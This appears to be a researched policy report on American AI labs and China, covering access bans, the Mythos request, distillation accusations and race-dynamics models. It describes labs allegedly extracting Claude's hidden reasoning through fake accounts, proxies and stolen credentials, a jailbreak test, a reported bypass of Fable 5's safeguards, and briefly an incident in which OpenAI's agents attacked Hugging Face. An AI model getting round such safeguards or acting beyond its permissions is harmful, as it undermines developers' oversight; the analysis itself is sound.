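Companies from the two countries have cooperated more directly on technical standards. GZERO Media's *American and Chinese companies set new standards* describes joint work through the World Digital Technology Academy, a Geneva organisation founded in 2023 under a United Nations framework. The standards cover the AI supply chain, including how to prevent data leaks and model tampering. Any company selling AI wants to avoid these dangers, and the engineers can discuss them without settling which country should lead.

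### Closing the door to Chinese customers

OpenAI never officially offered its models in China, but developers there reached them through virtual private networks (VPNs) and other services that disguise a user's location. In June 2024 OpenAI emailed these developers to say that from 9 July it would block traffic from unsupported locations to its API, the connection through which customers' software sends requests to its models. OpenAI gave little public explanation. The block was based on where traffic came from, so it did not in itself stop a Chinese company from using OpenAI's models through an office in Singapore.

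China was not on Anthropic's list of supported countries, but Chinese companies kept using Claude through subsidiaries elsewhere. In September 2025, Anthropic replaced its rule about location with one about ownership. *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) bars organisations that are subject to control from an unsupported region "regardless of where they operate", including any that are more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based there.

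If a company in Shenzhen owns 60% of a firm in Singapore, for instance, that firm loses access even if all its staff and computers are in Singapore. If the stake were 40%, the firm would pass the 50% test, though Anthropic could still argue that the Shenzhen company controls it. The test counts only stakes held by companies, so it wouldn't exclude a Singapore startup whose Chinese founders own the shares themselves. Anthropic does not explain in the notice how it will check who owns a customer.

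Anthropic gave two main reasons. Chinese law can compel a company to share data or help the intelligence services, regardless of what its managers want or where they work, so applications built with Claude might serve the Chinese military. Chinese companies could also use Claude to improve their own models, including by distillation, and then compete with American and allied firms. The first reason is about security, but the second is partly about protecting the business of American companies, including Anthropic.

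Anthropic's rule took effect immediately. It could apply to ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba, according to OODA Loop's *Anthropic to stop selling AI services to majority Chinese-owned groups*. The Decoder's *Anthropic bans companies majority controlled by China, Russia, Iran and North Korea* reported that it also covers companies controlled from those other three countries. The ownership test was new, but OpenAI had already imposed a block on China the year before. Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025) overlooked that block when it called Anthropic's rule the first time an American AI company had limited sales to China.

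An unnamed Anthropic executive told the Financial Times that the rule would cost the company revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. Anthropic had just announced that its revenue was running at more than $5 billion a year, so if the estimate is annual, it was giving up a few per cent of its sales. Outsiders can't check the figure. Even so, Anthropic could have sounded tough on China without giving up that much revenue.

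Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has fully blocked access from China. RTÉ reported that people there were still using ChatGPT and Claude through VPNs in September 2025, more than a year after OpenAI's block. The bans probably work better against large companies that need contracts, invoices and reliable service than against anyone willing to buy access through a middleman.

### What Google, Microsoft and Meta do in China

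Google pulled its search engine out of mainland China in 2010 and does not offer its Gemini models there. It has kept offices in the country, largely to serve Chinese companies that advertise to customers abroad.

Microsoft has stayed far more involved in China. It opened a research laboratory in Beijing in 1998, and it sells its Azure cloud services on the mainland through a local operator, 21Vianet. When OpenAI blocked Chinese developers in July 2024, Microsoft, its largest investor, said that eligible customers in China could still use OpenAI's models through Azure. Microsoft was also reducing its exposure to China, and in May 2024 it asked several hundred cloud and AI employees there to consider moving abroad.

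Meta tried to go further, agreeing to pay about $2 billion for Manus, a maker of AI agents that began in China and later moved to Singapore. Exame's *China teria solicitado uso de modelo mais avançado da Anthropic* (2026) reports that Beijing stopped the deal and that Chinese AI companies now need government approval to take foreign capital. Restrictions therefore come from Beijing as well as from American labs, and even a lab that wanted a Chinese partner would need Beijing's permission.

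Other American companies use Chinese developers' open models. Maxwell mentions that Airbnb runs its customer service agent on Alibaba's Qwen and that the coding company Cursor has used a version of Moonshot's Kimi. In November 2026 the Trump administration was considering requiring companies to disclose such use publicly, a much milder measure than a ban.

### The request for Mythos

In April 2026 a representative of a Chinese research institute asked Anthropic's staff for access to its Mythos Preview model, and Anthropic refused. The request came at a meeting in Singapore run by the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank. Anthropic had just announced the model, which is unusually good at finding flaws in software, and had limited it to the American government and about 40 organisations.

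The story comes from the New York Times, and retellings differ on what the representative wanted. Exame describes a request to give the Chinese government access, while the Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報's *美中AI競爭升溫* (2026) describes an appeal to change the policy so that China could obtain the model. The second version could have included banks or software companies that wanted to find their own weaknesses before an attacker did. That use is reasonable, and it is how Anthropic's approved partners were meant to use Mythos. But attackers could also use the model to find flaws, and Anthropic had already argued that Chinese companies can't refuse their government's demands, so it could hardly have agreed. It could in principle offer something smaller, such as reporting the flaws that Mythos finds in Chinese software to the people who maintain it.

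The request did not come from the Chinese government, at least not openly, but it alarmed the National Security Council in Washington, where some officials took it as proof that Beijing would try any route to American technology. Their suspicion had some basis, because governments do use Track II meetings to test ideas they don't want to propose officially. But if the White House treats an awkward question at a conference as a security incident, labs will have a reason to avoid future meetings.

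In August, Chinese officials were still privately asking why Anthropic denied China access to Mythos "for normal purposes", according to The Business Times' *China is getting more anxious about Mythos ahead of Trump-Xi meeting*. The article relied on unnamed people familiar with the officials' thinking.

The White House's June order against foreign access covered both Mythos and a public version, Fable 5. The order would have excluded even Anthropic's foreign employees, and the company instead withdrew both models from everyone. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* reported that officials acted partly because they suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. The claim rests on a single unnamed source, who did not identify the group or explain how it got in. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, publicly gave a different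 reason, saying that Anthropic had refused to fix a way around Fable 5's safeguards.

There is no public report of a similar Chinese request to OpenAI or Google.

### Where conduct and public position differ

OpenAI has restricted Chinese users more than its public statements suggest. Altman invited Chinese researchers to help with safety in June 2023, and 13 months later his company was blocking Chinese developers. When Lehane suggested in May 2026 that China could join a global AI body, people in China still couldn't officially use ChatGPT. The two positions are compatible, since a government can belong to a safety body without its citizens being OpenAI's customers. In talks, OpenAI has been about as open as its warmer statements suggest. It attended talks in Geneva, and three years later it let a Beijing organisation brief its technical staff.

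Anthropic's treatment of customers matches its public position most closely, since it asks Washington to keep American models from Chinese companies and had already done so itself at some cost. It has been slightly more open to dialogue than its reputation suggests. It sent people to talks in Geneva a year before Amodei proposed his entente, and to talks in Singapore a month before its policy paper endorsed such dialogue. Attendance is only weak evidence of openness, however, and the only exchange in Singapore that became public ended in a refusal.

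Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, has long called for international cooperation, but the company did not attend the Geneva meetings. It has since taken part in Concordia's discussions, which is more consistent with his position, though how much it contributed is unknown.

Microsoft has been the most willing in practice to cooperate with China. Smith talks about China mainly as a competitor for customers in other countries, but Microsoft has long done research and sold products there, and it kept supplying OpenAI's models in China after OpenAI stopped. Its cooperation is commercial and scientific, and it has no known part in the safety talks.

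Meta's attempt to buy Manus seems to conflict with Zuckerberg's wish for an American standard in open models, unless the aim was to bring Chinese-trained engineers into an American company. In that case, the attempted purchase was closer to recruitment than to cooperation.

xAI and Mistral have no known dealings with Chinese developers beyond signing the same pledge as Zhipu. For Mistral, which says little about engaging China, that is unsurprising. Musk predicted in 2023 that China would join an international effort to regulate AI, but xAI has made no visible attempt to help bring that about.

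## Do commercial interests explain the positions?

A company that sells access to a closed model earns more if its Chinese rivals are short of chips and its customers can't easily switch to cheap Chinese open-weight models. A company that sells chips, or builds products on models it can download, earns more if Chinese firms can buy chips and open models stay available. Critics accuse Anthropic of presenting its business interest as a national security concern, and Nvidia's support for chip sales and open models invites the same suspicion.

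The claim that commercial interests explain a company's position matters only if it means that the company holds the position because it is profitable, and would drop it if the opposite position were more profitable. It is easy to show that a position suits a company's business, but that does not show why the company holds it.

### What each company stands to gain or lose

| Company | Main business | Positions that suit it | Positions that could cost it |
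|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Closed models | Keep chips from China; stop distillation | Turns away Chinese-owned customers; wants compulsory tests, including for its own models |
| OpenAI | Closed models, with some open releases | Stop distillation; keep risky Chinese models out of some countries | Doubts that chip controls work; signed the open-weights letter |
| Google | Advertising, cloud services and closed models | Treats copying of Gemini as theft | Signed the letter; Hassabis would admit Chinese models that pass the American tests |
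| Microsoft | Software and cloud services, hosting many firms' models | Defends open models; wants American buyers to get chips first | None identified |
| Meta | Advertising | Wants American open models to be the world's standard | None identified |
| xAI | Closed models | Opposes unlawful copying | SpaceX signed the letter; Musk backed a slowdown |
| Mistral | Open models and European computing | Defends open models; wants European independence | The letter's arguments also protect its Chinese rivals |
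| Nvidia | Chips | Wants to sell to China; defends open models | None identified |

The labs also gain from chip controls as customers. They are among the largest buyers of advanced chips, and the chips Nvidia can't sell in China are available to other buyers.

Nvidia has the most direct commercial interest. Its licensed sales to China were worth billions of dollars before they stopped, so its interest now lies mostly in the chance that the market will reopen. Supporters of such sales usually argue that they keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology, but Nvidia would profit from them whether or not that is true.

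Nvidia profits when customers run open models themselves. Kimi K3 is so large that running it well takes Nvidia systems costing $4 million to $6 million per rack, according to Morningstar's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley*. A ban on Chinese models would cost Nvidia some of those sales, but the loss would be limited because customers who went back to Claude or ChatGPT would still need chips in a data centre. Nvidia has no known position on China that costs it money, so it is impossible to tell from its record whether its positions reflect belief or commercial interest.

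### The accusations of copying

Business and security concerns are hardest to separate over distillation. If the accusations are right, distillation both takes customers from American labs and gives Chinese companies abilities that the chip controls were meant to delay.

In February 2026, OpenAI told the House committee on China that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions and were systematically collecting its models' outputs, according to Just Security. The same month, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It named more labs that September in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). Most of the detailed public figures come from these two Anthropic reports.

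| Lab | Exchanges with Claude, February disclosure | Exchanges with Claude, September report |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not named | Over 151 million (May to July) |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million (May to July) |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No total known |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million (14 days in July) |

Because Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, the labs allegedly went through proxy services that resell access. These services spread requests over large networks of fake accounts and replace each account Anthropic closes. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the labs' requests with those of unrelated customers. By September, Anthropic was also reporting stolen credit cards and API keys, the credentials that let a customer's software use a model.

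The labs mainly wanted Claude's reasoning, which Anthropic tries to hide. DeepSeek asked Claude to imagine the thinking behind a finished answer and write it out step by step. Alibaba included in each request a fixed instruction that made Claude write out its reasoning before answering, then used the transcripts to train its Qwen models. At its peak, this campaign produced nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts.

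NDTV Profit's *Moonshot Secretly Routed User Requests Through Claude, Anthropic Says* reports Anthropic's allegation that Moonshot sent nearly 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude and presented the answers as Kimi's. Moonshot allegedly used 5,380 fraudulent accounts, most of which appeared to be in Singapore and Japan.

The September totals for Alibaba, Moonshot and DeepSeek add up to about 186 million exchanges, more than 11 times the February total, but the figures don't all measure the same thing. According to Inc. Russia, DeepSeek's 12.1 million were requests from its users that it had redirected to Claude, whereas the February figures describe prompts written to extract particular skills. Anthropic had also improved its detection since February, so part of the increase may be copying it would have missed before.

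### Washington's advisory and Beijing's reply

The White House took up the complaint in April. Its science adviser, Michael Kratsios, warned that distillation let foreign companies release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

In a joint advisory on 8 September, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the government's cybersecurity agency named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. CyberScoop quotes the agencies as writing that distillation forms "the core—not merely a supplement" of these companies' development strategy. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports, for example, that Z.ai had allegedly extracted billions of tokens, the fragments of text that models process, from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus by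 the middle of the year. The agencies also said that DeepSeek's famous $5.6 million training cost left out the cost of data obtained by distillation.

They were more cautious about Beijing's role, writing that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness", which is a much weaker claim than saying the government ordered them. They also suggested that American companies subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers without telling them. The Next Web points out that a customer wrongly suspected of distilling would then get worse answers and have no way of knowing.

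China's Commerce Ministry replied the next day that the accusations had no basis in fact or law. According to the translation in National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation* (2026), the ministry argued that distillation is a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, and that American companies extensively distil Chinese models. It also accused American security agencies of using state power on behalf of individual companies, and some American companies of abusing their market position by putting broad geographical restrictions in their user agreements. The ministry threatened countermeasures but said it was still willing to discuss AI with Washington.

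The ministry is right that distillation is common. Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, writes that his company, the American developer Zyphra, distils from other models because it is far cheaper than paying people to produce training data. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* cites an American lab that has learned from a Chinese model, Kimi. Thinking Machines Lab could lawfully do so when it developed its open model, Inkling.

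The difference is that Moonshot permits others to use Kimi by publishing its weights, while Anthropic says the Chinese labs got access to Claude with false identities and stolen credentials. The ministry's reply doesn't address the fake accounts. *The Distillation Panic* (bayesiansapien, 2026) summarises an essay in which Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, makes a similar distinction. He objects to the phrase "distillation attacks" because it lumps an ordinary training method together with fraud and jailbreaking.

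The ministry's complaint about user agreements is stronger. Sequoia notes that Western developers are not allowed to train on GPT or Claude outputs as they can on Kimi's. Those terms protect OpenAI and Anthropic from American competitors as well as Chinese ones, so fear of Beijing does not easily explain them. A memo from Fudan University (2026) likewise describes the dispute as a defence of American interests.

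Washington's penalties have so far concerned trade secret theft. In October it sanctioned five Chinese companies connected to a former Google engineer who had stolen such secrets, according to Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026).

### What outsiders can verify

Outsiders have been able to check very little of this. In February, Anthropic said it had identified the labs from internet addresses, payment methods and details attached to the requests. It also said that it had traced the DeepSeek accounts to specific researchers, and that MiniMax had redirected nearly half its traffic within 24 hours of a new Claude release. These are the right kinds of evidence, but Anthropic did not publish the underlying records. It said unnamed industry partners had seen the same activity, but if these were other American labs, they would share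 Anthropic's interest in stopping it.

The agencies' advisory adds some weight, since agencies have sources that companies lack. But the public can't tell how much the agencies found themselves and how much the labs gave them. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, complains that the advisory provided no evidence. The advisory's claims do include some detail, but the complaint is fair in that readers can't test them.

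Lawfare provides independent evidence of the trade in proxy access. It describes agents who create fake identities and, when that fails, travel to low-income countries to recruit real people who can pass the checks. It also reports that students, professors, software developers and hobbyists use the same proxies, so a proxy's traffic may not all come from labs. Anthropic says it can recognise distillers by their huge volumes of repetitive, narrowly focused prompts, but Latent Space cautions that it is hard to tell from API traffic whether the sender intends to train a model.

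None of the six accused companies responded to requests for comment on the advisory, and Moonshot declined to comment on Anthropic's September report. Lawyers often advise companies not to comment, so this is weak evidence against them.

In the Google case, a San Francisco jury convicted the engineer, Linwei Ding, of stealing trade secrets and of economic espionage, but the judge later dismissed the espionage counts, a decision the Justice Department is appealing. No court is known to have publicly tested the distillation claims in this way. Large-scale copying very probably took place, but the exact totals and each lab's share are still only the accusers' claims.

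It is harder still to say how much the copying helped. Beren argues that distilled data mostly gives a model a starting point, and that the large improvements come from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks whose answers a computer can check. But the two overlap. Anthropic says DeepSeek used Claude to grade answers during that kind of training, and that Alibaba used it to help build the practice tasks. The head of the ranking site Arena told The Information that Kimi K3 challenges the view that Chinese open models advance simply by learning from American ones. A post on Interconnected, written after a visit to Chinese labs, concluded that cutting off distillation would temporarily set back some of them, especially the independent ones, but that the big technology companies could manage without it.

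These doubts matter because Anthropic argues that Chinese progress doesn't show that export controls have failed, since the progress depends "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models. It adds that distilling at scale requires advanced chips, so the controls limit distillation too. On this reasoning, a Chinese lab that falls behind is evidence that controls work, and one that keeps up is evidence of copying, which calls for tighter controls. Anthropic may be right in both cases, but this leaves very little that could count as evidence against the policy. The claim that controls limit distillation is also weaker than it looks, since Amodei himself says that distillation lets China build better models than its chip supply would normally allow.

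### Prices, customers and a stock market listing

Chinese models are a commercial threat to closed labs, though nobody has shown how large. NDTV reports that cheap models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and others threaten to take market share from Anthropic and OpenAI. In blind tests on Arena in July, developers preferred Kimi K3 to every leading American model for front-end coding, which builds the part of a website or app that users see, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). In *I Tried Kimi K3 Inside Claude Code*, a user named Dubach reports paying $7.18 for work that he estimated would have cost $11.96 on Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and $23.92 on its Fable 5. He kept Anthropic's coding software and changed only the model, which shows how easily a customer can switch.

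American businesses such as Airbnb and Cursor have built on Chinese models. But a lower bill for one person's task doesn't mean a large company would save as much, especially if it has to buy the hardware to run Moonshot's K3 itself. When Moonshot launched K3, it also conceded that users would notice a gap between K3 and the best American models.

Anthropic had an unusual amount at stake in 2026 because it was preparing to sell shares to the public. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, the media scholar Karpf (2026) makes the case against the company well, partly because he accepts that Amodei's concern is genuine. He thinks Amodei's concern "takes a back seat to his commercial ambitions". By his account, Anthropic was winning the AI race, had just had two profitable quarters in a row, and was advertising a potential market of $30 trillion. Karpf writes that the company was calling for restraint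 but wasn't worried enough to delay going public.

Karpf also argues that Amodei's proposals for slowing down would all benefit Anthropic, since they would require its rivals to adopt testing practices that it already follows. That is true of some of the proposals, but a company that believed in safety testing would also start early and then ask others to join, so either conviction or self-interest could explain them.

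The slowdown itself is an even poorer test of commercial motives. It could protect Anthropic's leading position, or it could hurt the growth that investors were about to pay for. Anyone looking for a selfish motive could find one just as easily in a call to speed up.

### Where the money fails to explain the position

Commercial interests explain the difference between Nvidia and Anthropic fairly well, but they explain the difference between Anthropic and OpenAI much less well. Anthropic and OpenAI both sell closed models, need huge numbers of chips, and say that Chinese companies copied their work. Yet Altman has doubted that chip controls work, and OpenAI signed the open-weights letter that Anthropic refused to sign. OpenAI's public positions on open models are mixed, however. Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* quotes OpenAI's head of strategic futures,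 Dean Ball, warning that the dominance of open models could bring "full AI communism". Still, if selling closed models were enough to produce Anthropic's policy, OpenAI and Google should have been pressing for the same chip embargo.

The timing also suggests that Amodei's position comes more from conviction than from commercial interest. He proposed denying chips to adversaries in October 2024, three months before DeepSeek's R1 made Chinese competition a pressing concern for American labs and their investors. An executive could have foreseen that competition, but would have had little immediate commercial reason to spend political effort on it. Amodei's main argument for chip controls has barely changed since, although the commercial threat has grown a great deal.

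Anthropic also gave up some revenue when it barred Chinese-owned companies, which is better evidence than an essay that commercial interests don't fully explain its position. But the loss was small, and some of the customers it turned away were potential competitors that might have used Claude to train their models.

In his July statement, Amodei called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good", according to Hindustan Times. That concession does little to help a competitor if the most capable models are the most likely to fail a safety test. But Anthropic would have benefited more from an outright ban, which he declined to support.

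The record suggests that Anthropic's leaders believe their argument about chips, and that their commercial interests show more in how they describe distillation. OpenAI's positions have changed too much to support a similar judgement.

### Telling motive from conviction

A selfish motive doesn't make an argument false. Anthropic says that China can't make enough advanced chips, and anyone can check that claim against independent estimates such as Epoch AI's. Nvidia's claim that open models help defenders find and fix security flaws can also be checked independently.

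Motive matters much more when people have to take a company's word for something. Anthropic's count of Moonshot's exchanges with Claude rests on records that only Anthropic has. Anthropic gains if readers believe the count, which is a reason to discount it somewhat. The same applies to the Commerce Ministry's denial, since the ministry speaks for the accused industry.

Anthropic could remove much of that doubt by letting an independent auditor examine its records in confidence and publish a finding. It could also license American developers to distil Claude, a lawful route that Sequoia says is missing. If Anthropic is worried about Beijing, an American startup that learned from Claude would do no harm and might draw customers away from Chinese models. If Anthropic refused, that would suggest it was protecting sales, although it could reply that a distilled open model would lose Claude's safeguards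 whoever trained it.

Anthropic's stock market listing may also help. Securities law requires a company selling shares to the public to describe the important risks to its business, and penalizes it for misleading investors. The filing should therefore describe more carefully than any policy paper how much Chinese competition and distillation threaten Anthropic's revenue. For Nvidia, the most informative evidence would be support for a limit on sales that both Washington and Beijing would otherwise allow.

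## How do the companies square safety warnings with staying ahead of China?

Companies that warn about the dangers of AI need to explain why they keep building it and why they want America to stay in front. Anthropic has given the fullest answer. Amodei put it most plainly in a ChinaTalk interview soon after DeepSeek released R1. Asked how someone who had warned about racing had come to favour export controls, he said the two positions weren't really opposed. If the United States were two years ahead of China, he said, it could perhaps spend six months of that lead making its own systems safe and still be in front.

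Taken together with his later essays and Anthropic's May 2026 paper, the argument has four premises:

1. Powerful AI is dangerous whoever builds it, and more dangerous in the hands of an authoritarian government.
2. When two developers are neck and neck, both cut back on safety work for fear of falling behind.
3. A developer with a large lead can spend part of it on safety and still finish first.
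4. A large lead gives the United States bargaining power over China, including on AI safety.

If all four are true, keeping chips from China makes AI safer. Amodei said in the interview that a country can stay ahead by speeding up or by holding its rival back. Speeding up leaves less time to be careful, while export controls widen the gap without reducing that time. In June 2026 he listed chip controls and transparency laws among the measures that safety advocates had pushed for.

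He told ChinaTalk that the idea was a guess, that it "may be futile" and that there were "real trade-offs". He preferred it to relying on an agreement between the United States and China because a single law can bind OpenAI, Meta, Google and xAI, but nothing comparable binds the two countries. He still thought they should pursue treaties, which might make things 10% safer.

### Which companies accept which premises

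Anthropic holds all four, and it also thinks democracies can do harm. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI* lists four technologies that Amodei fears autocracies could turn on their citizens: swarms of autonomous weapons, mass surveillance, personalised propaganda and AI strategic advisers. He wants democracies to use AI for defence in every way except those that would make them more like their adversaries.

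OpenAI accepts most of the argument but has not clearly connected its parts. Kumari (2026) reports in *AI slow down* that Altman names two main dangers: humans losing control of AI, and one person or company gaining too much power. He also warned in 2024 that authoritarian governments would use AI to entrench themselves, and in June 2026 he and Pachocki wrote that competition makes restraint hard. Lehane's suggestion that Washington could use its lead to create a global body assumes that a lead gives bargaining power. But OpenAI has made no identifiable statement that America should build a lead over China in order to use it for safety.

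Hassabis shares the worry about competition, but he has said that a pause by the whole West would not help unless the rest of the world accepted minimum standards. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that a lead alone ensures safety. Musk agrees that superintelligence is dangerous, but he expected Beijing to see the danger too. Zuckerberg has said that superintelligence raises new safety concerns, but Meta's case for American leadership is about whose open models the world uses. Microsoft and Mistral have not taken a clear position on any of the four.

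President Trump wants the US to stay ahead of China but does not justify this on safety grounds. He has said that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Kumari, and he opposes any slowdown.

### How much time does a lead buy?

Amodei accepts that the size of the American lead limits how far democracies can slow AI development. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he thinks any slowdown must stop short of letting Beijing overtake them.

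Suppose a leader and a follower each normally gain one month's worth of capability every month, and the leader then stops training stronger models to test the ones it has. The follower would catch up in four months if the leader was four months ahead, or in 18 months if it was 18 months ahead, which is the middle of the range Anthropic wants.

Suppose the follower sees an opportunity and works 50% faster. It then closes one and a half months of the gap every month, so the leader has less than three months in the first case and a year in the second. In general, the time available is the lead divided by the follower's speed. If the leader slows down instead of stopping, the time available is the lead divided by the difference between the two speeds.

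| What the two developers do | Time with a 4-month lead | Time with an 18-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| Leader stops, follower keeps its pace | 4 months | 18 months |
| Leader stops, follower goes 50% faster | 2.7 months | 12 months |
| Leader stops, follower slows to half its pace | 8 months | 36 months |
| Leader slows to half its pace, follower keeps its own | 8 months | 36 months |

The possible pause is even shorter if the follower speeds up before it begins, for instance because export controls have alarmed its government. An 18-month lead then shrinks by half a month every month while both sides are still working. After a year the lead is down to 12 months, and the leader can pause for only eight months before the follower catches up.

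Amodei's own plan to use six months of a two-year lead for safety work passes this test. It would leave the leader 18 months ahead of a steady follower and 15 months ahead of a faster one. The lead in 2026 is too short for the same plan. Evaluators' results best support an estimate of six to eight months, so six months of testing would leave the United States zero to two months ahead.

Chinese labs might also slow down when American labs do, because they learn from American models. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* gives the example of American labs holding each new model back for six months longer. If following closely saves Chinese labs about six months, they would lose about that much time with new models to learn from, and the balance might hardly change. According to the article, limits on American labs' computing power or methods would reduce the US lead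 but probably not eliminate it, while release delays would preserve the lead or even widen it.

Unlike a pause in training, a delayed release lets a lab test one model while it trains the next. The lab loses sales but not capability. A delay also does less for safety than a pause would, because the lab keeps training the stronger model before anyone knows the test results.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a formal model of a leading and a following country, similarly concludes that the follower catches up faster if it relies little on the leader's advances. This creates a trade-off for Anthropic, because stopping distillation should widen the American lead but would also leave Chinese labs less dependent on American progress, and so less likely to slow down when American labs do.

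Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that America's lead should be measured in compute rather than months. He puts American AI compute at about nine times China's and thinks this advantage matters more as AI takes over research, because more chips then mean more AI researchers and more experiments. On this view, the United States could slow down and lose little or no speed overall. The argument could fail if China pooled its compute while American rivals couldn't, or if export controls collapsed, both of which he considers. If he is right, a gap of a few months between models is a weaker reason to hurry than Anthropic's warnings about a neck-and-neck race imply.

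### A mathematical model of the race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built a model that researchers still use as a starting point. It has four main variables:

- *n* is the number of teams trying to build the first powerful AI.
- *c* is a team's skill at building AI, drawn at random between zero and a maximum, μ. The higher μ is, the more skill matters compared with taking risks.
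- *s* is how much care a team takes, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete safety).
- *e* is enmity, or how much a team minds somebody else succeeding. At 0 it doesn't care who wins. At 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so taking more care slows a team down. The winner's AI then works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team scores 1 if it succeeds, 1 − *e* if a rival succeeds, and 0 if there is a disaster. The researchers looked for the Nash equilibrium, where no team can do better by changing only its own level of care.

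Suppose every team knows the others' skill, and the best team is ahead of the runner-up by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the runner-up can win only by cutting its own safety to *s* − Δ, and winning would then be worth *s* − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*) to the runner-up. The two values are equal when *s* = Δ/*e*, which is the highest safety the leader can choose before the runner-up would gain by undercutting it.

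This supports Amodei's claim that a lead allows more safety, since doubling Δ doubles the care the leader can take, up to the maximum of 1. But doubling the enmity cancels the gain. Armstrong and his colleagues give every team the same enmity, but the calculation depends on the runner-up's. Here, that is how bad an American success would look to Beijing. Amodei's offer to share AI's medical and economic benefits should reduce that enmity, while his aim of overwhelming military superiority should increase it.

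What the teams know about each other also matters. Armstrong and colleagues found, to their surprise, that the danger is lowest when no team knows anyone's skill, including its own. A team in the dark settles for a moderate risk, while a team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is close, has more reason to gamble. Their formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams when μ is 1:

| What each team knows | Enmity of 1 | Enmity of 0.5 |
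|---|---|---|
| Nobody's skill, not even its own | 50% | 0% |
| Only its own skill | 67% | 56% |
| Everyone's skill | 67% | 42% |

The percentages, which are not forecasts, show that teams are safer when they know everyone's skill than when they know only their own, unless enmity between them is high.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, find by contrast that hidden capabilities make restraint harder, because a firm can secretly build a larger lead before its rival can respond. In their model, two firms can change their speed at any time while a safety threshold rises steadily. Once the stronger firm passes the threshold, a disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible, and it grows more likely the further that firm gets above the threshold. If the danger is low, both firms race. If it is high, racing can't last, and a firm in the lead runs to a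 chosen distance above the threshold, then pauses until the threshold or its rival catches up. At intermediate levels of danger, either pattern can occur.

The two results differ mainly because the teams in the 2013 model choose their level of care only once, so knowing about a rival can tempt them to take risks but can't help them catch a rival cheating. The newer model is closer to the real competition, in which labs have years to watch and react to each other. However, Fudenberg and Koh wrote it about firms and say only that it might apply to the United States and China. Their model suggests that the American labs' habit of keeping their best models in-house for months makes restraint harder. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that racing encourages secrecy, which may make the problem worse.

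Other models give different results on whether fear of catastrophe restrains anyone. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), both sides race however large the disaster would be, because it would hit them equally and so doesn't affect the choice between moving first and waiting. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), self-interest can lead countries to a moratorium. The result depends heavily on how much worse each side thinks it is to come second than to share in a disaster, which no model can determine.

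None of this shows how a developer that is behind will behave. In the 2013 model, only the winner's AI can cause a disaster, but in reality a developer in second place can cause one too. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) tested the incentives in a game with human participants and found that those who fell behind chose unsafe development more often. The experiment did not test governments, but its result suggests that a large American lead could make American labs more careful and Chinese labs less so.

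### Are Chinese labs less careful?

Anthropic gives two reasons why AI would be worse in Chinese hands. One is that the government would use it for repression and war. As evidence, Anthropic cites Xinjiang, where the security services already combine facial recognition, biometric data and monitoring of communications. That evidence is strong, and it doesn't depend on how carefully Chinese companies test their models.

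The other reason is that Chinese developers take less care. Among the findings Anthropic relies on for this is that only three of 13 leading Chinese labs had published safety evaluations, none of which covered chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks. Because this counts only published evaluations, a lab that tested its models without publishing the results would look the same as one that tested nothing, though outsiders have no reason to trust tests they can't see.

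CAISI tested models' behaviour directly, using a common jailbreak, a trick for getting round the training that makes a model refuse. DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. A gap that wide is unlikely to be an accident of the test. But the test covers only one Chinese model, from May 2025, and one kind of failure. It doesn't measure how a model responds to a request without a jailbreak, or whether its developer could keep a more powerful system under control.

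Newer results are mixed. Anthropic cites an independent assessment from April 2026 in which Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 failed to refuse requests about weapons of mass destruction far more often than American frontier models did. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did better in CAISI's July tests, at least when a hacking request was openly malicious. The three tests covered three different companies and used different requests, so they can't show whether Chinese labs as a group are improving. Z.ai's decision to delay releasing its next model's weights for safety work is more encouraging, but it is only one lab's decision.

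Chinese labs therefore seem to have taken fewer precautions against misuse than the leading American ones, and open weights make the gap matter more. This is weaker evidence about the risk of losing control of AI systems. The most serious known incident of that kind, the attack on Hugging Face, involved OpenAI's agents. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) acknowledges that similar but less severe incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic.

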